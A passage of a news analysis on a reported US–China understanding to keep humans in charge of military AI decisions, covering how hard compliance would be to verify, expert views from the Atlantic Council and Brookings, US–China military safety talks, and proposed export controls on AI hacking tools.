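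Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance would be very hard to check because a single software setting may determine whether a weapon waits for human approval. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent is right, the new understanding covers more kinds of military action, but it is no easier to enforce.

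The understanding could still be useful. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies, and that commanders under pressure might come to rely on its recommendations. If both sides really keep a human in charge, a software error is less likely to start a war. But a human could still order a preventive attack on a data centre, and the understanding does not slow the development of more capable AI.

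Bessent said the rule on military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that the United States must stay ahead in AI. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and wanted moderate regulation for safety, but gave no details (Frudd). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk, but Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump's approach fits neither theory of bargaining perfectly. He negotiates because he feels ahead, but he doesn't seem to think that China has lost.

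Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two armed forces also discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and later met to discuss safety at sea and in the air. In Shenzhen the two governments agreed to write an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Better communication between commanders could help contain a crisis over Taiwan, whatever its cause.

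UDN reported that the next AI dialogue was due on 27 November, but by early December neither government appeared to have published any result. On 4 December, Anews reported, China's Foreign Ministry complained that American export controls were creating a "technological iron curtain". Beijing has also proposed its own export controls on AI tools that can hack and were trained with sensitive data. These controls would need no treaty or American inspectors. If they covered open-weight models like GLM-5.3, they could slow the spread of hacking tools to criminals, but China would lose some of the influence it gains by giving its models away.
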